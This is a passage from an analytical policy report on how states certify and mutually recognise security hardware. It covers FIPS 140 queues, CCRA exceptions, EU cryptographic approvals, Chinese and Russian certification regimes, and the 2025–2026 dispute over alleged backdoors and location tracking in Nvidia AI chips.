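The queue had changed by 30 November 2026. Thirteen of the modules on NIST's public list were waiting for a reviewer, and nine of them had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix, had waited 11 to 16 months. Newer submissions had overtaken them, so something other than the queue was probably holding them up, such as the fee a laboratory must pay before a review can start.

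Certificate numbers also suggest a faster pace. WinMagic announced certificate 5214 in early May 2026, and certificate 5601 existed by early December. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued nearly 390 in about seven months, and at that rate 181 modules would take three or four months. Some of these certificates may cover the same module under another company's name, so the real pace was probably a little slower.

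Automation may shorten the queue further. NIST and several companies have built a system that lets laboratories submit test evidence in machine-readable form. Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that the review process "has struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules. The system was still a demonstration in April 2026, when NIST presented a plan for adopting it, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*, so it can explain little of the improvement so far. NIST's goal, according to its status report (2026), is for organisations to test their own products with automated tools and report the results directly. This would suit algorithm tests, which have known correct answers, but a foreign government would have more reason to doubt a maker's own test of its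 tamper protection.

The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, issued on 22 June 2026, gave NIST 180 days, until 19 December, to revise its procedures so that validations go faster.

A single reviewing office also has advantages. Makers cannot shop around for a lenient reviewer, and every certificate reflects the same office's judgement. The long waits are probably due more to a shortage of reviewers than to having only one office. But when the United States and Canada eased the shortage by reviewing less thoroughly, they lowered the assurance of those certificates everywhere.

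### The end of FIPS 140-2

NIST had listed the date for retiring the previous version, FIPS 140-2, on its website since 2020. After 21 September 2026 the remaining certificates were to move to a "historical" list. US and Canadian agencies can keep using a historical module in existing systems but should not choose it for new ones. If the programme revokes a certificate, agencies must stop using the module altogether.

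NIST does not appear to have published how many certificates moved. Its website gave "over 1,000" active modules in both April and November 2026, so NIST had probably not updated the number. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) is a better guide. In December, Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in his collection of the public records. If his collection is complete, at most 854 modules can now be active.

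The change caused trouble even inside the US government. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) deals with companies that had built a validated module into a voting machine, but whose module became historical before the machine passed its own tests. They could not resubmit the module and would have had to replace it. The commission agreed to consider such modules case by case for machines submitted before 1 January 2027.

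Post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers, have created another bottleneck. OpenSSL, a library that many products use for encryption, added two of them in April 2025, and its validated version followed about 19 months later. Only 23 of the 854 records in Hurst's December count included either algorithm. Yet the White House order calls for federal agencies to use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030. Hurst warns that organisations can face a deadline with no validated product that lets them meet it.

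### What an outside state gives up

A government that relies on FIPS certificates also accepts NIST's timetable for algorithms. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that NIST will discourage today's main public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Foreign governments have no vote on NIST's drafts, but they can comment on them, as Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) invite any organisation to do in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. They can vote through their standards bodies on the text of ISO/IEC 19790, although NIST decides whether to adopt a new edition. The White House order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to choose NIST's post-quantum algorithms, which would extend NIST's influence.

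The timetable can take a certificate off the active list even if nobody has found a fault in the module. At the end of 2017 NIST tightened its rules on encrypting one key with another, and announced it would move every active certificate covering the older methods to the historical list. Makers had until the end of June 2018 to correct the paperwork. A ministry abroad that required an active certificate would have had to find another product or change its own rule.

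NIST does take account of what outsiders use. In the same year, it postponed a rule on key agreement because many internet protocols relied on methods that its standards did not yet include, and it asked for public comment on an older method that was still widely used. But this influence comes from having many users, so a small state with unusual needs has little of it.

Foreign governments also have no regular access to the evidence behind a certificate, no say in revocation and no committee like the CCRA's where they could raise a complaint. The Canadian centre points out that FIPS 140 has no requirements for a module's supply chain or for its maker's ownership and reliability, so buyers are left to assess these themselves.

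An outside government has no part in FIPS 140 reviews, but it gets the testing free of charge and can ignore any certificate. This works well for ordinary office products, but poorly for a government that wants to know whether it can trust a rival's proof-checking devices. A joint programme like the American and Canadian one would let that government take part in the reviews, but those two countries are close intelligence allies. Rivals running such a programme together would have to show each other's officials the laboratory reports on hardware that guards their own data centres.

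## When may a state refuse a foreign certificate on national-security grounds?

The United States and Canada review encryption modules together, but neither relies on their joint certificate alone to protect its secrets. States that recognise each other's certificates make a similar reservation. The CCRA members do so in article 3 of their arrangement, and the SOG-IS states used almost the same words in 2010.

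### Two grounds for refusal

A member may decline to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. In particular, under the same article, if a buyer is considering the product for protecting classified information, members may refuse the certificate "in respect of that application only".

This wording limits a refusal to one use of the product. Canada could reject the Japanese printer's certificate for printing classified reports but should still accept it for the ministry's personnel department. Neither distrust of the maker nor a general worry about national security is a ground for refusal. The article also makes no exception for power stations or telephone networks, although a weak product could do more damage there than in many classified offices.

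The legal ground is looser because it applies to any use and almost any kind of law. In their 1999 agreement, the SOG-IS members referred to law "applicable at the time", so laws passed after the agreement also counted. A government that wanted to keep out a class of products could therefore pass a regulation against them and then cite the conflict.

The SOG-IS members tightened this ground in 2010. The 1999 version also excused a member whose administrative rules or "official obligation" prevented recognition, whereas the later one mentions only law and regulation, except where classified information is involved. But the members also added a sentence that lets them make separate agreements about some sensitive government systems. The EU scheme has no comparable clause for refusing a single certificate. Instead, the 2019 Cybersecurity Act leaves defence and national security to the member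 states.

A government can also avoid a certified product without invoking article 3, by buying a different one. When Congress barred federal agencies from doing business with Hikvision, it did not dispute any certificate. The narrow wording of article 3 is therefore a poor guide to how often states turn away certified equipment for security reasons.

### National approval for classified use

Governments normally have a separate approval process for equipment that protects classified information. A certificate can be a condition for this approval, but the government still makes its own decision.

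In the United States, products that pass NIAP's Common Criteria process may be bought for national security systems, which are the networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work (NSA, 2023). According to NSA's guidance on its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, an agency that wants to protect classified data with commercial encryption must also follow a design that NSA has approved and register the finished system with NSA.

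These designs use two independent layers of encryption, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. For example, an agency can store classified files on a Samsung Galaxy phone if it adds Samsung's separate file encryption to the encryption built into the phone. NSA used to require that the two layers come from different makers. It now accepts both from one company if the company can show that their code differs significantly and that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two makers.

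Each product must also be on NSA's *CSfC Components List*. A foreign laboratory may do the testing, and the list includes Juniper and HPE products tested by Teron Labs, an Australian firm. But NSA waits until NIAP has listed the product, and for some technologies it requires options that NIAP does not require. It then considers the maker's supply chain, any foreign ownership or influence, and whether the maker has been willing to fix flaws. The maker signs an agreement with NSA promising, among other things, to fix vulnerabilities promptly. Samsung is on the list, so foreign ownership does not automatically exclude a maker, but NSA decides case by case, and a Common Criteria certificate would not cover most of what it considers.

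In Germany, BSI approves products for classified information in a procedure called *Zulassung*, which is separate from certification. In France, ANSSI grants a similar approval, the *agrément*. Other states accept the two agencies' certificates but do not have to accept their approvals. German law treats a French smart card with an EU certificate at the highest level as certified for ordinary purposes, but that certificate alone does not allow the card to be used to protect German classified information.

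The agencies have good reasons for keeping approval separate from certification. An approval can take account of secret intelligence about a supplier, which no public certificate could cite. It can also cover how the user will install the device and who will generate its keys. A foreign intelligence service also has much more reason to spend years attacking a military encryption device than an office printer.

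### A second state checks the first

EU institutions share classified information with 27 governments, so they cannot leave the choice of encryption equipment to each government alone. They also have no laboratory of their own to evaluate the equipment, so they have two member states examine each product.

The Council of the European Union's *IA Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process for Cryptographic Products* (2026), which the Council approved on 27 April, sets out the current procedure. The producing state evaluates a product and approves it for national use. An "appropriately qualified authority" from another state then carries out a second-party evaluation. If the product passes, this authority sends its report and a letter of recommendation to the Council's secretariat.

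The secretariat checks the papers and sends the letter to a committee of national experts, who have two weeks to object and can ask for the evaluation report. A state that objects has to give specific reasons and describe what would resolve its objection, and the secretariat tries to mediate. The Council's Security Committee then has another two weeks. Equipment for information up to "EU Secret" goes to the ministers in the Council for final approval, while the Council's Secretary-General has approved most equipment for lower levels.

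The results appear in the Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026), which names both evaluators for every product. The January edition has 59 entries, some of which are for successive versions of the same product.

| State | Products it evaluated first | Products it evaluated second |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 29 | 15 |
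| Netherlands | 13 | 19 |
| France | 11 | 12 |
| Sweden | 3 | 5 |
| Italy | 1 | 8 |
| Czech Republic | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 |

Five states did all the second evaluations. The other 22 accept the results, relying on two authorities instead of one. In eleven cases, the German and French agencies checked each other's work. These agencies accept each other's quick commercial evaluations without checking them, so they evidently consider mutual trust sufficient for ordinary products but not for classified ones.

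Second-party evaluation is a compromise between having every member state repeat the work, which could mean up to 27 evaluations per product, and mutual recognition, which requires one. It requires two, which cost roughly twice as much as one but protect the other states against a careless first evaluator, and against a dishonest one unless the two evaluators collude. Unlike a shadow certification, the second evaluation examines the product itself.

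The model has weaknesses that would matter more between rival states. The policy defines the producing state as the one that did the first evaluation, which need not be the maker's home country. For example, the list includes a phone encryption system made by the Swedish company Tutus that Spain evaluated first and Sweden second. This is probably harmless among EU members, but if the maker's own government had planted a weakness, it could have deliberately ignored that weakness in the second evaluation.

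The second evaluator also has little influence after approval. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw, the producing state alone assesses the risk and decides whether to request an urgent change to the approval. The Council's Security Committee can recommend a change itself, but only in exceptional cases and after consulting the producing state. Rival states would probably want the second evaluator to be able to suspend an approval on its own.

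An EU institution or a member state can also ask for an interim approval on operational grounds to avoid the second evaluation. The request must include a justification, an end date, the country of manufacture and details of who generates the keys. The Council classifies these requests and does not publicly name the products, so outsiders cannot tell how often this route is used.

Approval also depends on EU membership. A 2020 edition of the Council of the European Union's *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* warned that some products would lose their approval when Britain's withdrawal transition ended, even though they had not become easier to break. The 2026 list names no British evaluator, although SOG-IS members once accepted Britain's high-level chip certificates.

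Only two entries on the 2026 list are hardware security modules, the products that most resemble a proof-checking device. France and Germany evaluated the one made by Atos, and Germany and the Netherlands evaluated the one made by Utimaco. Both are approved only for "EU Restricted", the EU's lowest classification level. The list shows that allied states can share responsibility for such hardware, but it includes no example at the level of secrecy that a device controlling advanced AI might require.

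### Refusing the laboratory

States sometimes object to who tested a product rather than to the product itself. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, adopted rules against laboratories with ties to foreign adversaries. Nearly every electronic device sold in the United States must meet FCC limits on radio emissions, and many manufacturers prove this with tests from an FCC-recognised laboratory. The FCC estimated that about three quarters of these devices were tested in China.

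Under the 2025 rules, the FCC no longer recognises a laboratory if a prohibited entity owns or controls 10 per cent or more of it, or can direct its work. Prohibited entities include companies on several US security lists and the governments of countries that the United States has designated as foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia. The same rules apply to the private bodies that approve devices on the FCC's behalf and to those that accredit laboratories.

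Most of the rules took effect in September 2025. The FCC then began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it considered owned or controlled by the Chinese government. It had also asked for comments on excluding laboratories because of their location. That would affect Western testing companies with branches in China, which the ownership rule mostly does not affect.

The FCC excluded these laboratories because of who owns them, and it did not have to show that any had falsified a result. A harmless German router would therefore need new tests if its maker had used an excluded laboratory, while a Chinese router tested at a permitted laboratory in Ohio would satisfy this rule. The rule is easy to apply, and it avoids waiting for evidence that an intelligence service would try to hide. But the FCC's tests mainly concern radio interference, which is easy to measure again,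 so a laboratory has limited opportunity to use them to hide a security weakness. The stronger argument for the rule is probably that laboratories receive devices and their design documents before the devices go on sale.

A CCRA member could apply the same idea to security certificates. If it passed a law against relying on certain laboratories, it could cite the legal ground in article 3 and refuse their certificates for every use. The other members could protest that the arrangement already relies on certification bodies to judge and license laboratories. The refusal would be harder to argue against for proof-checking devices, because the laboratory would see the complete design and could find a working attack without reporting it.

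### Who may control a certified cloud provider?

European governments have argued about a similar question since drafting began on EUCS, a certification scheme for cloud services. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. France wanted the highest level to include protection from foreign law, as its national scheme, SecNumCloud, already did. Later drafts would have required providers at that level to be headquartered in the EU and not controlled by companies outside it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have met these conditions without handing control of the service to a European partner.

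The French case rests on a risk that technical tests cannot remove, because even a provider with strong security may have to comply when its own government demands data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate committee that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data.

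The Netherlands and several other member states opposed the requirement as a political condition in a technical scheme. They also worried about losing access to the leading providers and provoking the United States. A laboratory can test whether an intruder gets into a system, but assessing ownership takes a different kind of judgement, and the result can change when a company is sold. Opponents also argued that a European owner does not make a service secure.

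ENISA's draft of March 2024 dropped the ownership and headquarters conditions and asked providers to disclose where they keep data and which laws apply to them. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, publicly called for the conditions to return. The Commission had still not adopted the scheme when it proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026.

The dispute has been hard to settle partly because European schemes replace national ones. If the Commission adopted EUCS without the French conditions, France could lose SecNumCloud for the services the new scheme covered. With them, the Dutch government would have to accept a top level that excluded its preferred suppliers. Under ordinary mutual recognition, each state could have kept its own rule, but a joint scheme required them to agree on what security means, which they have been unable to do.

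The same question is more pressing for proof-checking devices. Even if a chip resists every attack in the laboratory, a government may be able to order its maker to sign a false update or surrender a key. A certificate that ignored this risk would omit one of the most likely ways to defeat the device. But if certifiers excluded every maker under the authority of a government with an interest in the outcome, few suppliers of advanced chips would remain.

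### What trade law allows

World trade law also places weak limits on how governments may treat foreign test results. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept each other's conformity assessments whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is equivalent to their own. The agreement lists national security among the legitimate reasons for regulating products. It does not cover the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so it does not apply to most refusals to accept certified products for government use. Those specifications fall under a separate procurement agreement, which has its own security exception.

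For other trade, states can turn to article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Governments disagreed for decades about whether "which it considers" left the whole decision to the state invoking the article.

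A panel first ruled on this in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed, holding that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed and that a state must describe its security interests in good faith. The state may then judge what is necessary, as long as the connection between its measures and the emergency is not implausible. Russia won on these tests because its relations with Ukraine had plainly amounted to an emergency since 2014.

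Later panels used the same approach, and some ruled against the state. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defences of its tariffs on steel and aluminium and of its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as Chinese. They found tension, but no emergency grave enough to justify the measures. The United States appealed, and maintains that only the state concerned can judge its security. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so these rulings have no legal force.

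If a complaint reached a panel, a state that had refused a foreign certificate for commercial chips would thus have to show some real connection to military supply or an emergency. If it lost, it could still appeal and leave the case undecided. The Russian case suggests that the defence might well succeed between major powers in open rivalry.

### Do the exceptions support recognition or empty it?

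The exceptions probably made recognition possible. The agencies that signed the CCRA include intelligence services, which would probably not have promised to allow every foreign certified product on a classified network. Without that obligation, they could accept each other's certificates for printers, switches and firewalls, where recognition saves a lot and few secrets are at stake. The arrangement kept growing with article 3 in place, and members do not appear to have used the article to escape their ordinary commitments. Another advantage is that refusing a product for one application leaves its certificate intact for all others.

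Critics could reply that states stop recognising foreign certificates where a wrong one would do the most harm. States accept foreign judgement on equipment they could replace, but rely on their own for equipment that protects their survival. On this reading, the growth of the CCRA is weak evidence that states would trust each other with anything important. China and Russia, whose certification rules put domestic control first, are even stronger examples of this reluctance.

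Both readings fit the evidence, because one explains why states joined and the other explains how much they promised. The second matters more for proof-checking devices. States insist on approving some kinds of equipment themselves, and a device that limits a rival's most powerful AI systems belongs in that category. An agreement that copied article 3 would let either side reject the certificate whenever it mattered. The best counterexample is the EU's second-party evaluations, in which governments accept foreign judgement on classified equipment. But EU states share a court, a budget and most of their enemies, and each product still needs two examinations.

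Refusing a certificate would also protect a state less when the devices are in a rival's data centre, because the state is not their buyer and cannot have them removed. It would lose its assurance that the rival is keeping the agreement, and could then only demand an inspection, carry on without assurance or stop complying itself.

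## How do China and Russia certify security hardware, and do they accept foreign certificates?

China and Russia have never promised to accept foreign certificates, so they need no national-security exception to reject them. Neither is among the 36 members that Common Criteria lists. The CCRA does extend beyond Western allies. India is an authorising participant and Pakistan's Ministry of Defence is a consuming one, so Pakistan has agreed to recognise Indian certificates, within the arrangement's usual limits, even though the two countries have fought several wars.

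Both states have adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, China as GB/T 18336 and Russia as GOST R ISO/IEC 15408, so different methods do not explain their absence either. A laboratory in Beijing and one in Bonn can work from the same security target. Chinese companies also get products certified abroad when it suits them, as Datang did with its smart-card chips in Norway. But a European company that wants to sell a firewall in China has to have it examined again there.

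### What China tests, and who tests it

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, companies may sell certain products only after a qualified Chinese body has certified or tested them against mandatory national standards. The government's 2023 list covers four kinds of network equipment, such as large routers and servers, and 34 kinds of security products, such as firewalls and intrusion detectors. The rule applies to sales to any customer. An amendment in force since January 2026 added penalties for selling a listed product without the certificate or test.

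China has separate rules for encryption, and they used to shut out foreign companies. In 2009 the European Communities (the EU's name in trade matters at the time) complained that only approved Chinese companies could make products whose core function was encryption. According to the complaint, published in the WTO's *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), foreign-owned companies could not get a licence even if they manufactured in China.

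China's Cryptography Law of 2019 and its revised Commercial Cryptography Regulations, in force since July 2023, promise foreign-invested companies equal treatment and forbid officials to demand source code. Certification is voluntary unless a product affects national security or the public interest and appears on the government's list. However, operators of critical infrastructure must use encryption products that have passed Chinese certification and whose algorithms the State Cryptography Administration has reviewed.

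Chinese security hardware usually uses the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encrypting data. Chinese laboratories test modules against GB/T 37092, a national standard with four levels that closely follows ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. An American module at level 3 would probably meet most of the Chinese requirements for physical protection, but it would still need new algorithms and a new certificate.

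The third set of rules, graded protection, applies to networks rather than products. Operators grade each network from 1 to 5 according to how much harm its failure would do. Networks at grade 3 and above include many systems in banking and regional government. Rules from 2007 require these networks to use security products from makers under Chinese ownership or control, so a foreign firewall could be ineligible even if it passed every test. The products' core technology must also be Chinese, and the maker must declare that it has not deliberately left any back doors.

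| Foreign product | Who examines it in China | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall or other listed security product | A qualified Chinese certifier or laboratory, before any sale | Mandatory national standards |
| Encryption product for critical infrastructure | A Chinese certifier | Algorithms that the State Cryptography Administration has reviewed |
| Security product for a network at grade 3 or above | A Chinese certifier or laboratory | Maker under Chinese ownership or control |
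| AI chip, which is not on the 2023 list | Nobody, as a rule | The regulator can still question the maker or review purchases |

The last row leaves regulators a lot of freedom. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announced that memory chips from the American company Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The CAC cited relatively serious security problems but did not publish the technical findings, so outsiders could not judge whether the chips had a flaw.

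### Thirteen products and three trading partners

China tried to introduce compulsory security certification for commercial products ten years before the Cybersecurity Law. In August 2007 it notified the WTO of rules for 13 kinds of product. A US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks (2008) lists them, including firewalls, secure routers, secure databases and the operating systems of smart-card chips. In March 2008 the Chinese certification agency announced that the requirement would apply from 1 May 2009.

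Other states could challenge China's testing requirement in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, because China had agreed to eight years of annual reviews when it joined the organisation. In the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2008), the United States argued that other countries required such testing only for sensitive government and national-security uses, while China wanted to require it for ordinary commercial products. The United States also asked whether China had studied what other countries did.

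Japan objected to who would do the testing, because Chinese law allowed only Chinese bodies to certify products and no foreign body had yet been admitted to the compulsory scheme. In the WTO's *Seventh Annual Transitional Review Mandated in Paragraph 18 of the Protocol* (2008), China replied that foreign certifiers could qualify only through government-level agreements, and that it had already signed 20 agreements with bodies from 15 countries or regions, covering matters such as factory inspections and test results. These agreements concerned China's general compulsory mark for goods such as cars and household appliances, and none appears to have covered security evaluations.

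China's answer resembles the CCRA's reasoning, since CCRA members also insist that governments vouch for certifiers. But the CCRA offers governments a known route to acceptance, with a visit and a vote, while China decided case by case whether to negotiate at all.

*중국 정보보안기기 강제인증제도 대응현황*, an article in a South Korean standards monthly, reports that governments asked China to withdraw the scheme partly because testing might leak manufacturers' technical information. South Korea raised the matter at the WTO and in bilateral talks with China.

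China gave way in stages. In September 2008, Vice Premier Wang Qishan promised to delay the final rules while Chinese and foreign experts continued their talks. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), three Chinese agencies dropped the certification requirement for commercial sales on 29 April 2009, two days before the original deadline, and said they would apply it only to government purchases, starting on 1 May 2010. The Chinese certification agency told the law firm Pinsent Masons the same thing.

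The European Communities still objected to the narrower scheme because they feared it would reach state-owned banks, insurers, and energy and telecoms companies, which make up a large part of the Chinese market. Japan made a similar point in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2009), noting that China considered the scheme exempt from the WTO's rules on technical barriers because it now covered only government procurement, but that outsiders could not tell what counted as government procurement.

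The governments never took the dispute to a WTO panel, so nobody ruled on whether the original plan was a security measure or a trade barrier. There is a case for each. China's 2009 *Provisions on the Administration of Compulsory Product Certification* list national security first among the purposes of compulsory certification, and a government that buys foreign firewalls has good reason to examine them. But some of China's other measures from the same period look like protection for domestic industry. The United States complained in 2009 that Chinese officials would approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, a Chinese alternative. According to the American paper, which the WTO circulated, the officials admitted they had no published rule for this.

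The compromise lasted seven years, until the Cybersecurity Law made testing compulsory again for commercial sales. By then the "global norm" the Americans had appealed to was weakening elsewhere. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require companies selling firewalls or tamper-resistant microprocessors in the EU to get an outside assessment, even for sales to private customers. China's 2007 plan would attract less criticism today for covering commercial products, but its trading partners would still object to Chinese bodies doing all the testing.

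### Russia's two security agencies

In Russia, security agencies run certification themselves. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), under the Ministry of Defence, certifies products such as firewalls, operating systems and antivirus software. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, certifies encryption. Government bodies need certified products to protect state information systems, and a foreign certificate does not replace the Russian one.

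FSTEC sorts products into six levels of trust and reserves the top three for systems that hold state secrets. Its evaluators look for ordinary weaknesses and for "undeclared capabilities", which are functions the maker has not documented. The FSB grades encryption products by the capability of the attacker they should resist, much as the AVA_VAN scale does, and requires Russian algorithms such as the ciphers Magma and Kuznyechik.

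Evaluators may need the source code to look for undocumented functions. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian reviewers inspect the code of security products to get certificates. Reuters counted 13 Western products that Russian officials had reviewed this way between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the following three years. The companies generally held the reviews in secure rooms where nobody could copy or change the code.

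Symantec, an American antivirus company, stopped cooperating because it did not consider one of the laboratories independent enough of the Russian government. American officials were particularly worried about the FSB's role. Three months earlier, US prosecutors had charged two FSB officers over the theft of data from some 500 million Yahoo accounts.

In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a Russian laboratory to review the code of ArcSight, which the US military used to detect intrusions into its networks. The company said that the review took place under its supervision outside Russia and that no code had left the site. Reuters found no cyberattack that had used a source-code review. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2018 that requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon when they have let certain foreign governments inspect their code.

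Western certification also normally includes source-code inspection from EAL 4 upwards, and the American certification body belongs to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks. A Russian company seeking an American certificate would have the same reason to worry as Symantec had. Western companies objected to the connection between the people inspecting their code and a hostile intelligence service, and a better test procedure cannot remove that connection.

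Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has mostly excluded Western security products instead of retesting them. FSTEC suspended dozens of certificates for Western products that spring, after their makers stopped supporting customers in Russia. A presidential decree of May 2022 then banned government bodies, state companies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products made in "unfriendly" countries from 1 January 2025. Western makers can no longer gain access to these customers by letting Russia inspect their code.

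### What did China allege about the H20?

The dispute over Nvidia's AI chips began outside any certification programme. Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to meet American export limits and sell it in China. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that Chinese customers should remain "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

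On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over the possibility that its H20 chip could be tracked and switched off remotely (Fortune, 2025). It told the company to explain the "backdoor" risks and hand over supporting documents. Its main grounds for suspicion were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had allegedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down was already mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* includes an English translation of the announcement.

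Neither of these is a finding about the H20. The CAC published no test of the chip with its summons and does not appear to have published one since. It asked Nvidia to prove that the chip was harmless, which is much harder than proving that a particular weakness exists.

Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues against building such functions into any chip because hackers could exploit them. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993 with built-in government access, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Reber was answering both the Chinese regulator and American politicians who wanted such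 controls. But Nvidia offered no independent examination either, so its customers had to rely on its denial.

The technology for locating chips exists. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern Nvidia chips can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Researchers have demonstrated this with the H100, a more powerful relative of the H20.

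This supports part of the CAC's claim, but the method is very different from a hidden tracker. It needs a network connection and software on the chip's host computer that answers the signal, so an operator can refuse to take part. It also cannot switch the chip off.

China discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip without waiting for proof. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by 12 August 2025 the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies advising against the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers win sales that would have gone to Nvidia. It may have had a similar motive for the compulsory certificates in 2008.

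The pattern continued with the H200, a stronger chip that President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell to China from December 2025. By November 2026 Nvidia was selling only small quantities, partly because the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

### The American bills on chip location

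American lawmakers wanted location checks for their own security reasons. Smugglers were moving restricted chips to China through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, and the few officials who enforce export controls could not track the shipments. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to require checks on where exported chips end up, and members of both parties introduced a House version.

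The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of it differ. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and would accept some existing business practices instead. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites supporters who say it would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification. Both accounts could be right if the department could accept verification that does not need a new function in the chip.

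The bill's December 2026 wording supports the same conclusion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December the leaders of both chambers and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it. A companion measure would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, so the location checks would mostly affect chips in third countries.

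On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had previously opposed mandatory tracking, and an industry group it belongs to had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from operating data and signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

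Fleet Intelligence is now mandatory for foreign neoclouds, which must send its data to a service run by Nvidia to show American auditors where the chips are. Reber's post had defended tracking software on the ground that it was optional and under the user's control. The software's agent, the part that runs on the customer's servers, is open source and only reads data, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, so it is not the hidden kill switch that Reber denied. A Chinese official could still reasonably cite the requirement as evidence that Nvidia will track its chips when the US government wants it to, although it does not show that the H20 contained anything secret.

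China's latest protests concern access to chips more than their design. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on chips in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The United States could have made almost the same complaint about China's certification rules in 2008. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

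### Why nobody could settle the question

Nvidia and the CAC had no shared body to take their dispute to. China does not belong to the CCRA, and even a member would have had no certificate to contest, because nobody had evaluated the H20 under the arrangement. A WTO panel could have judged whether China was restricting trade unfairly, subject to the security exceptions, but would have had no laboratory to examine the chip. Chinese laboratories could buy and test an H20, but Nvidia's other customers would have little reason to believe their findings, just as China had little reason to believe an American laboratory that cleared the chip.

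A laboratory in a neutral country might have been more credible. To rule out hidden functions, it would need the design files, the firmware (the software built into the chip) and a way to confirm that the chips on sale matched the files. Nvidia would have to disclose the details of its most valuable products, and Chinese chipmakers would benefit if those details leaked. The laboratory would also have to repeat part of the work whenever Nvidia issued new firmware, because an update could add a hidden function.

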